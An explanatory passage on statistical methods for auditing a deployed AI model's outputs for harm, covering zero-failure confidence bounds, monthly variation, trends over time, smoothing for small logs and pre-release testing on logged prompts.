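If reviewers read 294 outputs from each of 12 monthly logs and find none harmful, the 95% upper bound on the average harm probability for the year is 0.085%. The bound holds even if the probability changed from month to month, because an uneven year with the same average is less likely to produce 12 samples with no harmful outputs. But it applies only to the average. If the harm probability were 1.01% in one month and zero in the other 11, all 12 samples would still contain no harmful outputs 5% of the time.

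A faulty update can affect an entire month, so for predicting the next month, each month is closer to a single observation, and twelve observations are not many. Suppose a company vouches for the next month's outputs, without reading any of them, once a certain number of consecutive logs have passed. If exactly one of 20 months is bad, and each month is equally likely to be the bad one, the last month is bad 5% of the time. So after 19 passes, the company would wrongly vouch for a bad month at most 5% of the time. (If there were two or more bad months, an earlier log would probably have failed.) After 12 passes, the risk could be as high as 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

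This argument fails if the coming month differs from the others in a known way, such as a new model version, or if the harm rate is rising steadily. Deming warned that averages and standard deviations ignore the order of the data, and recommended plotting results over time. If reviewers find 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 14 harmful outputs in six equal monthly samples, the average is 6. The same counts in reverse order would have the same average but would not be alarming.

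If a company's log is small, one month may contain too few outputs for a useful estimate. Two remedies that Elliott and colleagues consider for small hospitals could also work here: a moving average over several periods, or a hierarchical model, which estimates how much the true rates vary and moves each noisy estimate toward the overall average. Both make estimates steadier but can hide a sudden deterioration, so the company should still report each month separately.

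Before releasing a new model version, the company can run it on prompts from the latest log. If it gives harmless answers to 299 randomly chosen prompts, the company can say with 95% confidence that the new version would give harmful answers to fewer than 1% of prompts like those in the log. This test requires reading only 299 answers, and it separates a change in the model from a change in the users. It works best for single questions. In a longer conversation, the user's second message was a reply to the old model's first answer, so a realistic test would need new or simulated users.
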